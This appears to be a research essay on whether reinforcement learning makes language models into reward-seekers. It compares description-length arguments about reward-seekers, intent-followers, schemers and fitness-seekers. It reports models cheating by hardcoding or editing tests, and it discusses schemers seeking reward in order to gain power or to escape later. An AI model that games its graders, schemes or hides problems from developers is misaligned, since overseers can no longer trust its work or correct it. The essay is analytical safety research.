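# Is "maximize reward" a simple goal? Simplicity and description-length arguments about what reinforcement learning teaches a model to want

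## What a model's goal is, and what "simple" means

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries something, a scoring process gives the result a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, after a stage called pretraining. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and picks up most of its information about the world.

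Researchers in AI safety disagree about what reinforcement learning teaches a model to want. Some expect it to produce models that pursue reward, largely because they think this goal is simple. They argue that a model that already has a concept of its reward needs only a short extra rule, such as "get as much of that as possible", and that this rule works on every training task. Others answer that doing what the user wants takes no longer to state, that goals unrelated to training are even shorter, that "reward" is a complicated idea, or that a network contains no goal whose length anyone could measure.

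### From a score to a changed model

Training on one coding task goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a task, for example a description of a function to write.
2. The model acts. It writes out its reasoning, runs code, edits files and submits an answer.
3. A grader scores the result. The grader is whatever process does the scoring: automatic tests, a reward model (a second network that imitates human judgements of quality), a written rubric, or a mix of these. The score is the reward.
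4. An algorithm changes the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely and actions that led to low reward become less likely.

An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. It is often one transcript, but *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an exception. If developers train a model to confess when it has cheated, the confession earns its own reward and so belongs to a different episode from the work it describes.

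Nothing in step 4 requires the model to know that a score exists. The update makes some actions likelier, but as the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs*, that leaves open what internal objective it creates, if any. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the purpose for which a process selects a system from the goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in a bottle but pursues no goal. The paper's maze example shows how a learned goal can differ from the purpose. An agent scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in training. Someone would have to test the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't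 doors to find out which goal it had learned.

The word "goal" has a strict and a loose sense in these debates. Hubinger and colleagues use the strict sense, in which a goal is an objective that the network explicitly represents and uses to choose among possible actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, uses a looser sense, in which a motivation is a pattern that "votes for" actions it believes will bring about some outcome. The essay uses this definition to predict what a model will do and does not claim that the network contains a distinct part that represents the goal. The loose sense is enough for prediction, but talk of a goal's length leans towards the strict sense, because it treats the goal as a particular thing that has a length.

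### Five models that pass the same test

Suppose a user asks for a function, `is_prime`, that returns True for prime numbers and False for the rest. The grader runs some tests, one of which checks that the function returns True for 7. A competent model writes the obvious code, passes every test, and gets full reward. At least five kinds of model would do this, for different reasons.

To tell them apart, someone has to make the tests conflict with what the user asked for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this on a large scale by altering the tests in standard coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In one example, the altered test passes only if the function returns False for 7, so a correct function fails and any submission that passes must have broken the specification.

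| Candidate | What its actions depend on | What it does about the number 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Its beliefs about what the grader rewards | Adds a line that returns False for 7, if it thinks the tests decide the score |
| Intent-follower | Its beliefs about what the user or developer wants | Writes the correct function, lets the test fail and reports the faulty test |
| Instruction-follower | What the instructions in front of it say | Adds the line if told to make all tests pass; writes the correct function if told to put the specification first |
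| Schemer | A longer-term goal of its own, with reward only as a means | Usually the same as the reward-seeker, as long as a high score helps its plans |
| Patchwork of heuristics | Many context-bound habits with no single goal behind them | Whatever habit a failing test sets off: editing the test, skipping it, or rechecking the arithmetic |

The beliefs in the reward-seeker's row matter because its behavior depends on them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. Earning high reward is not enough. If a reward-seeker believes that a reviewer will read the code and mark down special cases, it should write the honest function, and it will then look just like the intent-follower.

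Following a user's intent differs from following their instructions when the instructions are poorly worded. A user who types "make the tests pass" almost certainly wants a working function. A model that follows intent will try to write one, while a model that follows instructions literally will just try to make the tests pass. Actual models are hard to classify this way. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, tasks whose tests contradicted each other. Both models cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that asked only for code matching the specification and forbade changes to the tests. A stricter prompt, which told the model to stop and report inconsistent tests, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. A pure instruction-follower would not have cheated under the looser prompt either, since that prompt already asked for code matching the specification.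 The drop under the stricter prompt is consistent with instruction-following, but also with a reward-seeker that reads the prompt for clues about what the grader will accept.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a schemer and a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Carlsmith defines schemers as models that seek reward in order to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. He compares the two to employees, one of whom enjoys getting good performance reviews, while the other wants them because they lead to a raise and eventually a nicer house. On an ordinary working day they act alike. Researchers have proposed an "honest test" to separate them, in which developers credibly offer high reward for something harmful or useless. The reward-seeker should take the offer, and a schemer concerned about its future should turn it down. Such tests may not give a clear answer. *A Toy Environment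 For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* pits an explicit instruction against a hint about reward. In the discussion under it, a co-author rejects the common reading that a late training version of o3 merely sought reward on the episode. In the co-author's opinion, the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The model reasoned at such length about what its testers really wanted that its transcripts would support nearly any reading.

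Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, illustrate the patchwork with a model that always attaches a "skip this" marker to difficult tests and never reasons about reward. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls such habits "reward-instilled reflexes" and contrasts them with "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex continues even when circumstances change and it no longer earns reward, whereas flexible pursuit adapts. A patchwork need not be very large. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that if developers only ever use a handful of grader types, one motivation per type could be enough for maximum reward.

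When the tests are sound, all five candidates earn full marks, so the update does not favor any of them. Faulty tests separate some of them. The intent-follower loses points on every broken test, and the instruction-follower loses points whenever disobeying would score higher. The same essay therefore counts reward-seekers, well-tuned patchworks and (with some reservations) schemers as maximally fit, and ranks the motivations that developers intend below them. This handicap comes from the reward, not from simplicity. It may also be smaller than it sounds, because models stop well short of perfect scores. The essay guesses that many current models finish training without ever having tried the cheats that would have raised their reward.

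### Bits and pointers

When several candidate goals earn the same reward, the training method's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Inductive bias is a method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network trained on dots that lie roughly on a line is more likely to learn the line than a wild curve through the same dots. *The behavioral selection model* lists several biases that might matter for motivations, including ones towards whatever pretraining left behind, towards computation that runs quickly, and towards simplicity, which is the one at issue here.

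Description length measures how simple something is by counting the bits in its shortest complete description in a fixed language. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three bits are enough to pick one item out of eight, because each answer halves the number of items left. Picking one item out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. If a model's stored knowledge consisted of exactly 65,536 concepts and "reward" were one of them, 16 bits would be enough to identify it.

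Those 16 bits only give the location of the entry for reward. The entry holds what the model knows about scores, graders and training, and it is part of the world model, the general store of knowledge that the model needs for other purposes. A pointer is whatever in the network marks an existing concept as the thing to pursue, and it is the only part of the goal that has to be added.

Pointing to a concept can take far fewer parameters, or weights, than storing it. Carlsmith estimates that storing an idea as complex as honesty would take roughly a million parameters at most in a network with a trillion. For the pointer, he supposes that there are 2^50 concepts to choose from, or about a million billion. The average label then needs at most 50 bits, and at one parameter per bit a pointer would take up about one twenty-billionth of the network. He doubts that the picture of a goal slot with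 a pointer in it is reliable, and the figure is not a measurement.

The figure of sixteen bits also depends on every concept having a label of the same length, but labels can differ in length. Suppose 16 favoured concepts have labels that begin with 0 and continue for four more bits, while all other labels begin with 1 and continue for sixteen more. A favoured concept then takes 5 bits to specify, and any other takes 17. If only one of "reward" and "what the user wants" is favoured, that one is the simpler goal by 12 bits. This calculation cannot show which concepts have short labels in a real network, and some researchers would rather count parameters or lines of code than label lengths.

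### The argument in three premises

With these terms in place, the simplicity argument for reward-seeking looks like this:

1. The model already has the concept of reward in its world model.
2. Making reward the goal takes only a short addition, a pointer to that concept.
3. Among the ways of earning the same reward, training favours those that need shorter additions.

Training should therefore tend to produce a reward-seeker. The argument also relies on a reward-seeker having, in Redwood Research's words, "a single goal that applies across all contexts", while a patchwork of habits needs a new habit for each new kind of task.

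Critics of premise 1 doubt that there is a single concept of reward for a goal to point to. Carlsmith breaks the reward process into the data collected about the model's behaviour, the evaluation of that data, the score, the record of the score in memory and its use in the update. He treats these as one because they vary together during training. But a model that pursues the stored number could later behave differently from one that pursues the reviewer's good opinion, and a grader that mixes tests with several rubrics adds even more things the goal could point to.

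Some people reject premise 2 because they think learned behaviour is only habit, in which case there is no addition to measure. Others accept that a network can have a goal but disagree about how to measure the goal's complexity. This disagreement matters because the 12-bit example shows how much the answer can depend on the measure used.

One problem with premise 3 is a lack of evidence. Networks prefer simple functions, like the line through the dots, but this does not establish that they prefer simple goals. The order in which a model learns things may also fix its motives before any preference for short descriptions can take effect, which is called path dependence. And a goal that is short to write down can take a lot of computation to follow. A reward-seeker has to work out what the grader rewards on each task, so a bias towards fast computation would count against it.

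A reader could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, for two reasons. First, if the model also has a concept of "what the user intends", a pointer to it may be just as short as a pointer to reward, and the premises would then favour the intent-follower equally. Second, almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to earn reward, so training could pick whichever of those goals has the shortest label, which may well be shorter than the label for reward.

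## The case that maximizing reward is the shortest goal

The case for reward-seeking was first about scores and only later about simplicity. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined a company, Magma, training a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks using human ratings and automatic measures of performance. She expected Alex to end up "playing the training game", meaning it would make its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers and knowingly disregard their intentions whenever these conflicted with reward.

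Cotra's reason was that people make predictable mistakes when they rate things. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have scored higher by fudging the evidence for a sun-centred solar system than by reporting it. A model that watches for such cases scores higher than one that is always honest, even if the cases are rare. If Magma somehow removed them all, the two strategies would only tie. Cotra thought the training game would still be more likely, but she didn't defend that view in her report.

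Simplicity would matter most when two strategies earn equal reward, and some people expect it to favour honesty, because a deceiver has to maintain one set of beliefs and present another. Cotra replied in *Appendices*, a companion page on Cold Takes, the blog that published her report. She agreed that honesty might win if it earned almost as much reward as deception, but she expected the gap to be too large. She was much less sure what Alex would ultimately want. She thought it "very plausible" that training would give it a jumble of motives, much as selection for genetic fitness gave humans desires for sex, money and prestige.

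A year later Carlsmith described the goal more exactly. His "reward-on-the-episode seeker" values doing well by some part of the reward process for its own sake, and cares only about the current episode. He thought it natural to favour this hypothesis at first, because goals close to reward do lead to highly rewarded behaviour, whereas developers can expose a goal such as curiosity by building tasks in which curiosity isn't rewarded. But a model that wanted as much reward as possible over all time might behave well now to gain power later, and Carlsmith would count it as a schemer. So the goal has to be something like "reward on this episode", and the restriction takes extra bits to specify unless the model's concept of reward already includes it.

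In his January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls reward-seeking "a natural hypothesis because it's a simple goal" and adds that it requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. He makes the argument in only a few sentences, and each part of it needs explaining.

### The model already represents its grader

A goal can be a short pointer to a concept only if the model already has that concept. Cotra expected a model as capable as Alex to learn about its own training from receiving human feedback, helping with machine-learning research and reading about systems like itself. She compared it to an English major who knows how the professor's politics affect the grades. In Cold Takes she added that a model might understand "reward" before reinforcement learning starts, from reading papers on the subject, and so might adopt maximizing it as a goal almost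 immediately.

Højmark and colleagues report that two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. They also cite Anthropic's findings about the internals of its models. A monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes (simple classifiers that read information out of a network's activations) showed that the model distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat in from those that are not. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

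The steering result is the most informative of these because it shows that the grader representation affects what the model does, whereas a probe can find information that the network never uses. But it doesn't show that the model wants reward, since a model that cares about the user might also think about how someone will check its work.

The argument needs only the weaker finding that models have a concept of reward, which looks fairly safe to assume for current frontier models. But this gives reward no special advantage, since Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model also has strong reason to represent its user and its developer.

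### One goal for a thousand kinds of task

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 families of tasks, such as fixing bugs, proving theorems and answering customers' emails, and the model acquires a separate goal for each family. If each goal is a 16-bit pointer, the goals take 16,000 bits in total. A model with the single goal "get high reward" needs only one 16-bit pointer. The difference grows by 16 bits with each new family of tasks.

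Variety in training favours reward-seeking for another reason. In a maze experiment that Cold Takes describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a gem that was always yellow, and the agent learned to go for yellow things. Training with gems of many colours would stop "go for yellow" from working. Varied training can't do the same to "get high reward", because training still reinforces high reward whatever tasks the developer adds. A model that anticipates the grader correctly leaves nothing to penalize, as Højmark and colleagues point out, so broader training can't remove the habit of anticipating it.

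Cotra expected variety in the training tasks to also make reward-seeking more useful. A model that works out how to get the most reward in each episode should do better than one that relies on stored heuristics, especially if it often meets unfamiliar situations. On a narrow set of tasks, relying on simple heuristics might lose the model very little reward. She thought a developer could conceivably design a narrow set in which being helpful, honest and harmless always earned the most reward, though this would be difficult.

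The figure of 16,000 bits may be too high, because it assumes that each family needs its own goal, when many families may share a type of grader. With five types of grader and one goal for each, the separate goals take 80 bits, and the single goal saves only 64. The calculation also leaves out the model's knowledge of how to do the tasks, which any competent model needs whatever its goal.

A more serious problem is that the single goal saves space only to the extent that the model can combine it with what it already knows about graders to work out local goals when it needs them. Given the task of writing `is_prime`, a reward-seeker has to get from "high reward" to "pass these tests". If the network ends up storing "pass the tests" as a habit for coding tasks anyway, and similar habits for everything else, then the general goal adds 16 bits to the 16,000 instead of replacing them.

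Trained models may not have one goal for all contexts either. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on long tasks that resemble its training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model produced by Anthropic researchers that cared about exploiting the reward in coding contexts and behaved well in chat. Such a model needs a goal for coding, something else for chat, and a way to tell which situation it is in. The full description might still be short, but it has to include more than a single pointer to reward.

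### No detour through a distant goal

A schemer can also have a single goal for all contexts. For example, wanting to fill the world with paperclips would give it a reason to score well on all thousand families of tasks. Mallen grants in Redwood Research's essay that schemers share this kind of simplicity.

He thinks they need an extra computation, however, roughly "do well in training because this helps my long-term goal, and if something else would help more, do that instead". During training the alternative never comes up, because the schemer's best plan is always to score well. The part that would make it stop seeking reward therefore goes unused, and Mallen expects that it might atrophy, if it ever formed. The model would then seek reward for its own sake. Similarly, Carlsmith's employee who wants good performance reviews to buy a house might forget about the house after enough years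 of chasing reviews.

*The behavioral selection model* attributes atrophy to simplicity, since a network is simpler without circuitry for circumstances that never arise in training. In the toy figures, a pointer to reward takes 16 bits, so a schemer can save at most 16 bits by having a goal with a shorter label. If the schemer's extra computation adds more than that, the reward-seeker is simpler overall. Nobody knows how many bits the extra computation adds in a real network.

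Disuse alone wouldn't remove this circuitry, though. Training changes the weights that affect the model's output, so reward neither strengthens nor weakens a circuit that has no effect on the output. The circuit would have to fade for some other reason, such as a general pressure towards small weights or the network reusing its weights for something else. The circuitry may also not be idle. Carlsmith describes schemers as checking for opportunities to escape or defect. A schemer that checks on every episode, and always concludes that it should wait, uses the circuitry each time. That might keep the circuitry from fading, but it would add work to every task.

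### Why training would prefer the single goal

Even if maximizing reward is the shortest goal that fits, this matters only if training favours short goals. It might do so in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

*The behavioral selection model* suggests that general goals might win because they take fewer parameters to represent. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so it could use the spare ones for something that raises its score, such as knowledge of a programming library. On the toy figures, this effect is very weak. At one parameter per bit, 16,000 bits would take up about one in 60 million parameters in the trillion-parameter network that Carlsmith imagined, and it is hard to see how freeing them could noticeably raise reward.

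The effect would be larger if separate habits took far more parameters than pointers. Carlsmith's rough ceiling for storing a concept as complex as honesty is a million parameters. If each habit took that many, a thousand habits would take a billion, or 0.1% of the network. That might be enough to matter, but the argument would rest on an assumption about how networks store habits that counting pointers can't support.

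Regularization, which discourages complicated or extreme solutions during training, could favour short goals even when they don't improve the score. A common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if the updates keep rebuilding it. This could slowly erode a set of redundant habits while leaving a single heavily used goal intact. But weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, and a goal that is short to describe could still need large ones. Mallen lists regularization as a possible reason without working out how it would act on goals. He also mentions Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses, but this doesn't explain how training would come to prefer simpler goals.

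His remaining reason is about how widely a goal applies, not how short it is. Training reinforces a pattern of thought whenever it contributes to a rewarded action, so a pattern that applies in more circumstances gets reinforced more often. With a thousand equally common families of tasks, a goal that is active in all of them gets a thousand times as many chances to grow as a habit that is active in one. The goal would still have the advantage if it took 500 bits to describe and the habit took 5.

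*The behavioral selection model* compares this with pretraining. Training a language model on a passage makes it better at reproducing that passage and also strengthens general patterns that help predict it. Because these patterns recur in other passages, they receive more updates and make up much of what the model learns. Something similar could happen when a model meets a new kind of task for which it has no habit. If it knows what would score well and acts on that knowledge, training strengthens the tendency to act on it.

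This is probably the most persuasive of the mechanisms, because it follows from how the updates work and doesn't depend on tiny savings in storage. A toy model of training across many environments can make it precise. But the mechanism works only if thoughts about the grader already influence some of the model's actions, a condition that no calculation of length would reveal. If they never do, the update has nothing to strengthen, and training won't find the goal of reward by this route, however short that goal is. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover the strategy, since it works in so many environments.

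### Other goals that are just as simple

Mallen's own essay shows that the argument doesn't single out reward. Borrowing a term from biology, he calls a motivation fit to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training and selection to preserve it, so that it still influences the model after deployment. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected in this way, or wants something that directly leads to selection. Reward is one such thing, and Redwood Research describes several others that are about as simple and about as compatible with training.

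One relative is a model that seeks the return on each action. In basic reinforcement learning, the update to an action taken at time t depends on its return, which is the reward that follows it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose value. Suppose an episode has three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The return is 1 + 0 + 1.62 = 2.62 for the first action, 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 for the second and 2 for the third. A return-seeker choosing the third action would care only about the last reward, since it has already received the earlier ones.

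Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of the episode. If they don't discount it, every action has the same return, which equals the reward for the episode. A return-seeker and a reward-seeker then behave identically throughout training, and neither simplicity nor reward gives much reason to expect one over the other. They can behave differently when actions in the same episode receive different returns, or when the training algorithm limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action.

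Another related kind of model wants to be deployed after training, whether or not this brings reward. Mallen calls it a deployment influence-seeker. A test that honestly offers high reward for behavior that could get the model replaced should distinguish it from a reward-seeker, because the influence-seeker would turn the reward down. Mallen thinks being selected may be a more natural goal than reward and could arise in more ways. For example, a schemer might become an influence-seeker if it still wanted to be selected but lost the goal that selection was meant to serve.

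The atrophy argument also poses a problem for influence-seekers, as Mallen concedes in a footnote. As long as reward alone decides selection, they never use their willingness to give up reward in order to be selected. Developers' tests before release could exercise that willingness, but they would also exercise a schemer's caution. Atrophy therefore gives no reason to expect influence-seekers rather than schemers.

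Mallen's other examples include a model that wants, above all, for developers never to notice anything they would want to fix, and a model that believes it is following the user's wishes but has come to think that users want whatever earns reward. The second might be hard to classify even with complete access to its weights, because it has the goal of an intent-follower but its beliefs make it act like a reward-seeker.

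If each of these goals has a 16-bit label, they tie in the toy calculation. The label for "reward" might be shorter if models encounter the word more often, but the behaviour that training reinforces doesn't show which label is shortest.

In Redwood Research's essay, Mallen also says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers of any kind will arise. One of his reasons is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to the training prompt telling the model to exploit the grader, so a model that does so is following instructions. Well-meaning motivations can then earn close to the maximum reward, which makes training less likely to replace them.

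He also doubts that real models will have clean versions of any of these goals. His May 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes current misbehaviour, such as hardcoding answers to tests or playing down problems, as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. He thinks much of the danger comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. This is a weaker prediction than counting bits suggests, because a model with a partial drive towards reward and several decent motives has a longer description than the shortest one available.

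Mallen also doubts the generality that makes the goal seem simple. Reward applies to every training task only because a grader scores each one. Outside training there may be no score, and he thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do then. It might act as if it were still in training, or fall back on whatever else it cares about. He suspects that concepts like reward and return fit too few situations to remain central to the thinking of more powerful systems.

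### What has to be true of the rivals

The argument compares maximizing reward with its alternatives, and the result depends on the alternative. A patchwork of heuristics does worse only if it needs many separate parts and those parts take long descriptions. A small patchwork is only slightly longer to describe than a single goal, so the pressure against it would have to come mainly from new tasks that its habits don't cover.

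To favor a reward maximizer over a schemer, the argument has to assume that the schemer's extra reasoning from a long-term goal to seeking reward is a disadvantage that outweighs the advantage of a goal with a shorter description. It also has to assume that training tends to remove this reasoning, which is doubtful if the schemer uses it in every episode.

The intent-follower is the hardest case for the length argument, because a pointer to "what the user wants" covers the same thousand families with the same 16 bits. To call reward the shorter goal, one has to assume that the model's concept of the user's wishes is harder to point to than its concept of reward. Cotra avoids this assumption by arguing that intent-followers lose points whenever the grader makes a mistake. On that argument, reward-seeking would win even if it were the longer goal, provided the lost points outweighed the difference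 in length.

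## The case that following intent or instructions is as short

Simplicity favours a reward-seeker over an intent-follower or an instruction-follower only if reward is easier to specify than "what the user wants" or "the instructions in this prompt".

There isn't much reason to think that "maximize reward" is a shorter goal than following intent or instructions. A model that fixes bugs for strangers has to work out what they meant, because people leave out most of what they want. Someone who asks for `is_prime`, for example, usually doesn't say how fast it should run. Even a reward-seeker needs a good idea of what users want. Most graders are meant to reward doing what the user wants, so a guess about the user is often the best available guess about the score. The instruction-follower's goal refers to something even more accessible, the text of the prompt, which is already in the model's input.

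### Kirk's objection to Hubinger

The reply that both goals need only a pointer grew out of an argument about schemers. Evan Hubinger argued for expecting schemers in a talk he posted as evhub (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He treated a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its procedure for choosing actions, and its goal. In his toy analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, all the candidate models share a world model and a procedure, so only the goal can make one simpler than another. Almost any long-term goal will do for a schemer, so it can have a very short one, whereas a model that sincerely wants what training rewards must have that particular goal.

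Robert Kirk objected in a comment under Hubinger's talk that a schemer earns high reward on purpose, so its world model must contain a full specification of the training objective and a way to refer to it when planning. If the sincere model's world model lacks this specification, the schemer's world model is longer by that amount, so leaving the specification out of its goal doesn't make the schemer shorter overall. If both world models contain it, the sincere model's goal can refer to it too, which makes that goal about as short as the schemer's. Kirk pictured a goal as a concept, or a weighted combination of concepts, that the model already has, so the goal would not need to repeat what the model knows about the objective.

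Kirk was comparing a schemer with a model that wants the training objective itself, but the same reasoning applies to reward and intent. A reward-seeker needs an entry for the user's wishes in its world model in order to predict its grader. An intent-follower with the same world model needs only one pointer to that entry to use it as its goal. The reward-seeker also needs one pointer, to a different entry.

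### What a pointer can cost

Carlsmith estimates that a network with a trillion parameters would use at most a million of them to represent a concept like honesty. He assumes that the network devotes at most 1% of its parameters, or ten billion, to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, which gives an average of at most a million parameters each. He calls the estimate conservative, and it probably is. An unabridged English dictionary has around 500,000 words, and if each stood for a concept of this kind, the average would fall to 20,000 parameters.

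Every candidate includes this length, so only the pointer can make their total lengths differ. Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits for pointing at one of 2^50 concepts assumes a reasonably efficient system of labels and a goal whose label is about average in length. The second assumption is more doubtful, since an unusual concept might have a longer label.

He also asks why a complicated concept should be harder to point to than a simple one. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but for someone who has already learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

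The two goals differ in length only if we imagine something like a database in which simple concepts come first. Carlsmith puts pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355, which take 4 and 17 binary digits to write. In a second example, he puts the goal that the developers specified at location 12,634 and reward at 35,364, which take 14 and 16 digits, so reward is the longer goal by two bits. Carlsmith invented these locations to make a point about schemers, so they aren't evidence of which concept comes first in a real network, but they illustrate how small the gap could be.

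Concepts that matter a lot during training may be easier to turn into goals, and Carlsmith points out that this would help both the developers' goal and reward. It is hard to say which it would help more. The user's request is in every prompt, while the score usually isn't in the text the model reads.

### If the weights store no concepts

Hubinger replied to Kirk that the schemer needs its pointer only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs. It can work out anew each time what the training process rewards and why it should comply, whereas a model that sincerely wants the training objective needs that goal in its weights.

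Kirk at first replied that rebuilding the pointer on every decision takes machinery too, and that a sincere model could adopt the output of the same machinery as its goal. An extreme case eventually persuaded him. Suppose training finds the shortest possible model, regardless of the order in which a network would learn things. Its world model might be little more than a description of physics, and it would work out everything else while running, including the existence of users and graders. Its weights would contain no entry for "reward" or "what the user wants". A schemer could get by with any short goal plus general reasoning, but a model that reliably wanted the training objective would need that objective written out in full.

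This answer supports the simplicity argument for the schemer but not for the reward-seeker, whose goal also needs a full description. And it describes a network very unlike a language model. Pretraining stores many concepts in the weights, and researchers have found representations of the grader inside current models. A network that started from physics on every request would need a huge amount of computation before it could begin the user's task. I give the answer some weight as a claim about shortest programs, but little as a prediction about models trained on text.

 

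### Counting the exceptions

A two-part code can show how much the pointer matters relative to everything else. It describes the best-scoring behaviour across training as a rule plus a list of the episodes in which the rule doesn't give the best-scoring action. Suppose there are 10,000 training episodes, and the only two options in each are doing what the user wants and exploiting the grader. The intended action scores best in 9,800 episodes, and the exploit scores best in the other 200, or 2%. The rule "do what the user wants" covers the 9,800, and the list has to include the 200.

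There are C(10,000, 200) ways to choose 200 episodes out of 10,000, so identifying the right set takes

log₂ C(10,000, 200) ≈ 1,409 bits,

or about 7 bits per exception. Naming a single episode takes about 13 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, which makes it shorter. Stating how many exceptions there are adds a few bits, which the figures below leave out.

| Exceptions in 10,000 episodes | Share | Length of the list |
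|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 49 bits |
| 10 | 0.1% | 111 bits |
| 20 | 0.2% | 205 bits |
| 100 | 1% | 803 bits |
| 200 | 2% | 1,409 bits |

Carlsmith's entire 50-bit pointer takes about as many bits as specifying four exceptions. Even if pointing at the user's wishes took the full 50 bits and pointing at reward took none, five episodes in 10,000 where the grader rewards the wrong thing would matter more than that difference.

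When exceptions have something in common, a rule can describe them in fewer bits than a list. If 180 of the 200 exceptions are coding tasks with tests that contradict the written request, the model could add the rule "if the tests contradict the request, satisfy the tests". With 50 bits for the condition and 50 for the action, the rule takes 100 bits. The remaining 20 exceptions take another 205, for a total of 305 bits instead of 1,409. At this rate of disagreement, a 100-bit rule shortens the description once it covers about 18 exceptions.

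The resulting model follows the user's intent and has one bad habit in coding. A broader rule, "whenever something else would score higher, do that", would cover all 200 exceptions. But a model with this rule does whatever scores best in every episode, so the instruction to follow the user's intent no longer affects its behaviour, and a pointer to reward alone describes the same behaviour in fewer bits. Whether flawed graders produce a reward-seeker or an intent-follower with a few bad habits therefore depends partly on how varied the flaws are.

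The comparison so far favors the reward-seeker by giving it an empty list of exceptions, but its beliefs about the grader can be wrong. It may write the honest `is_prime` for a reviewer who never reads the code, or special-case the number 7 and lose points under a rubric it didn't expect. If it misjudges its grader in 1% of episodes, its list takes 803 bits, and its advantage over the intent-follower falls from 1,409 bits to about 600. If it misjudges 3%, its list takes about 1,940 bits and the intent-follower is the shorter model. The intent-follower can also misread its user, and its own 2% should include those mistakes.

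So how often each goal leads a model to disagree with its grader matters far more than the length of the pointer. The calculation is crude, though. Training doesn't produce an explicit list of exceptions. An intent-follower that ignores them just earns less reward on those cases, and no one knows how to convert lost reward into bits. The 2% should also include only exploits that the model finds, because an exploit it never tries earns no reward and so exerts no training pressure. The calculation also leaves out the computation that each goal requires and the question of what "reward" refers to when a grader has many parts.

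### Changing the instruction instead of the grader

Developers can shorten the intent-follower's list of exceptions by repairing the grader or the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on one of its model families, describes such exceptions in software repair. Agents asked to fix a bug found a published fix and built their patch from it. The patch could pass the tests, which is what the reward measured, but the developers wanted the agents to work out the repair from the bug report. Xiaomi prepared its environments to prevent this, screened them with adversarial tests and audited the training as it ran. It also trained the model on corrected examples, in which the model reflects on a faulty reasoning step, revises it and continues the task as specified.

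*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) leaves the grader unchanged. During training, it adds an instruction to exploit the grader, and it removes the instruction when people use the model. In the `is_prime` example, the training prompt might say that only the tests count and that the solution need not be general. An intent-follower will then return False for 7 and earn full reward, so the episode no longer needs to be on its list of exceptions. If such permissions cover 190 of the 200 exceptions, the list shrinks from 1,409 bits to 111. That is still more than the 50-bit pointer, so the permissions would have to cover nearly all the exceptions to make the list shorter than the pointer.

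Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the effect occurs because the added instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This explanation fits the two-part code because surprise can be measured in bits. An event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so an exploit that the model would produce once in a thousand attempts takes about 10 bits, and one that it would produce half the time takes 1.

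In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

Wichers and colleagues sketch the mechanism as an equation:

change learned without the instruction = k × (level that training rewards − level that the instruction already elicits)

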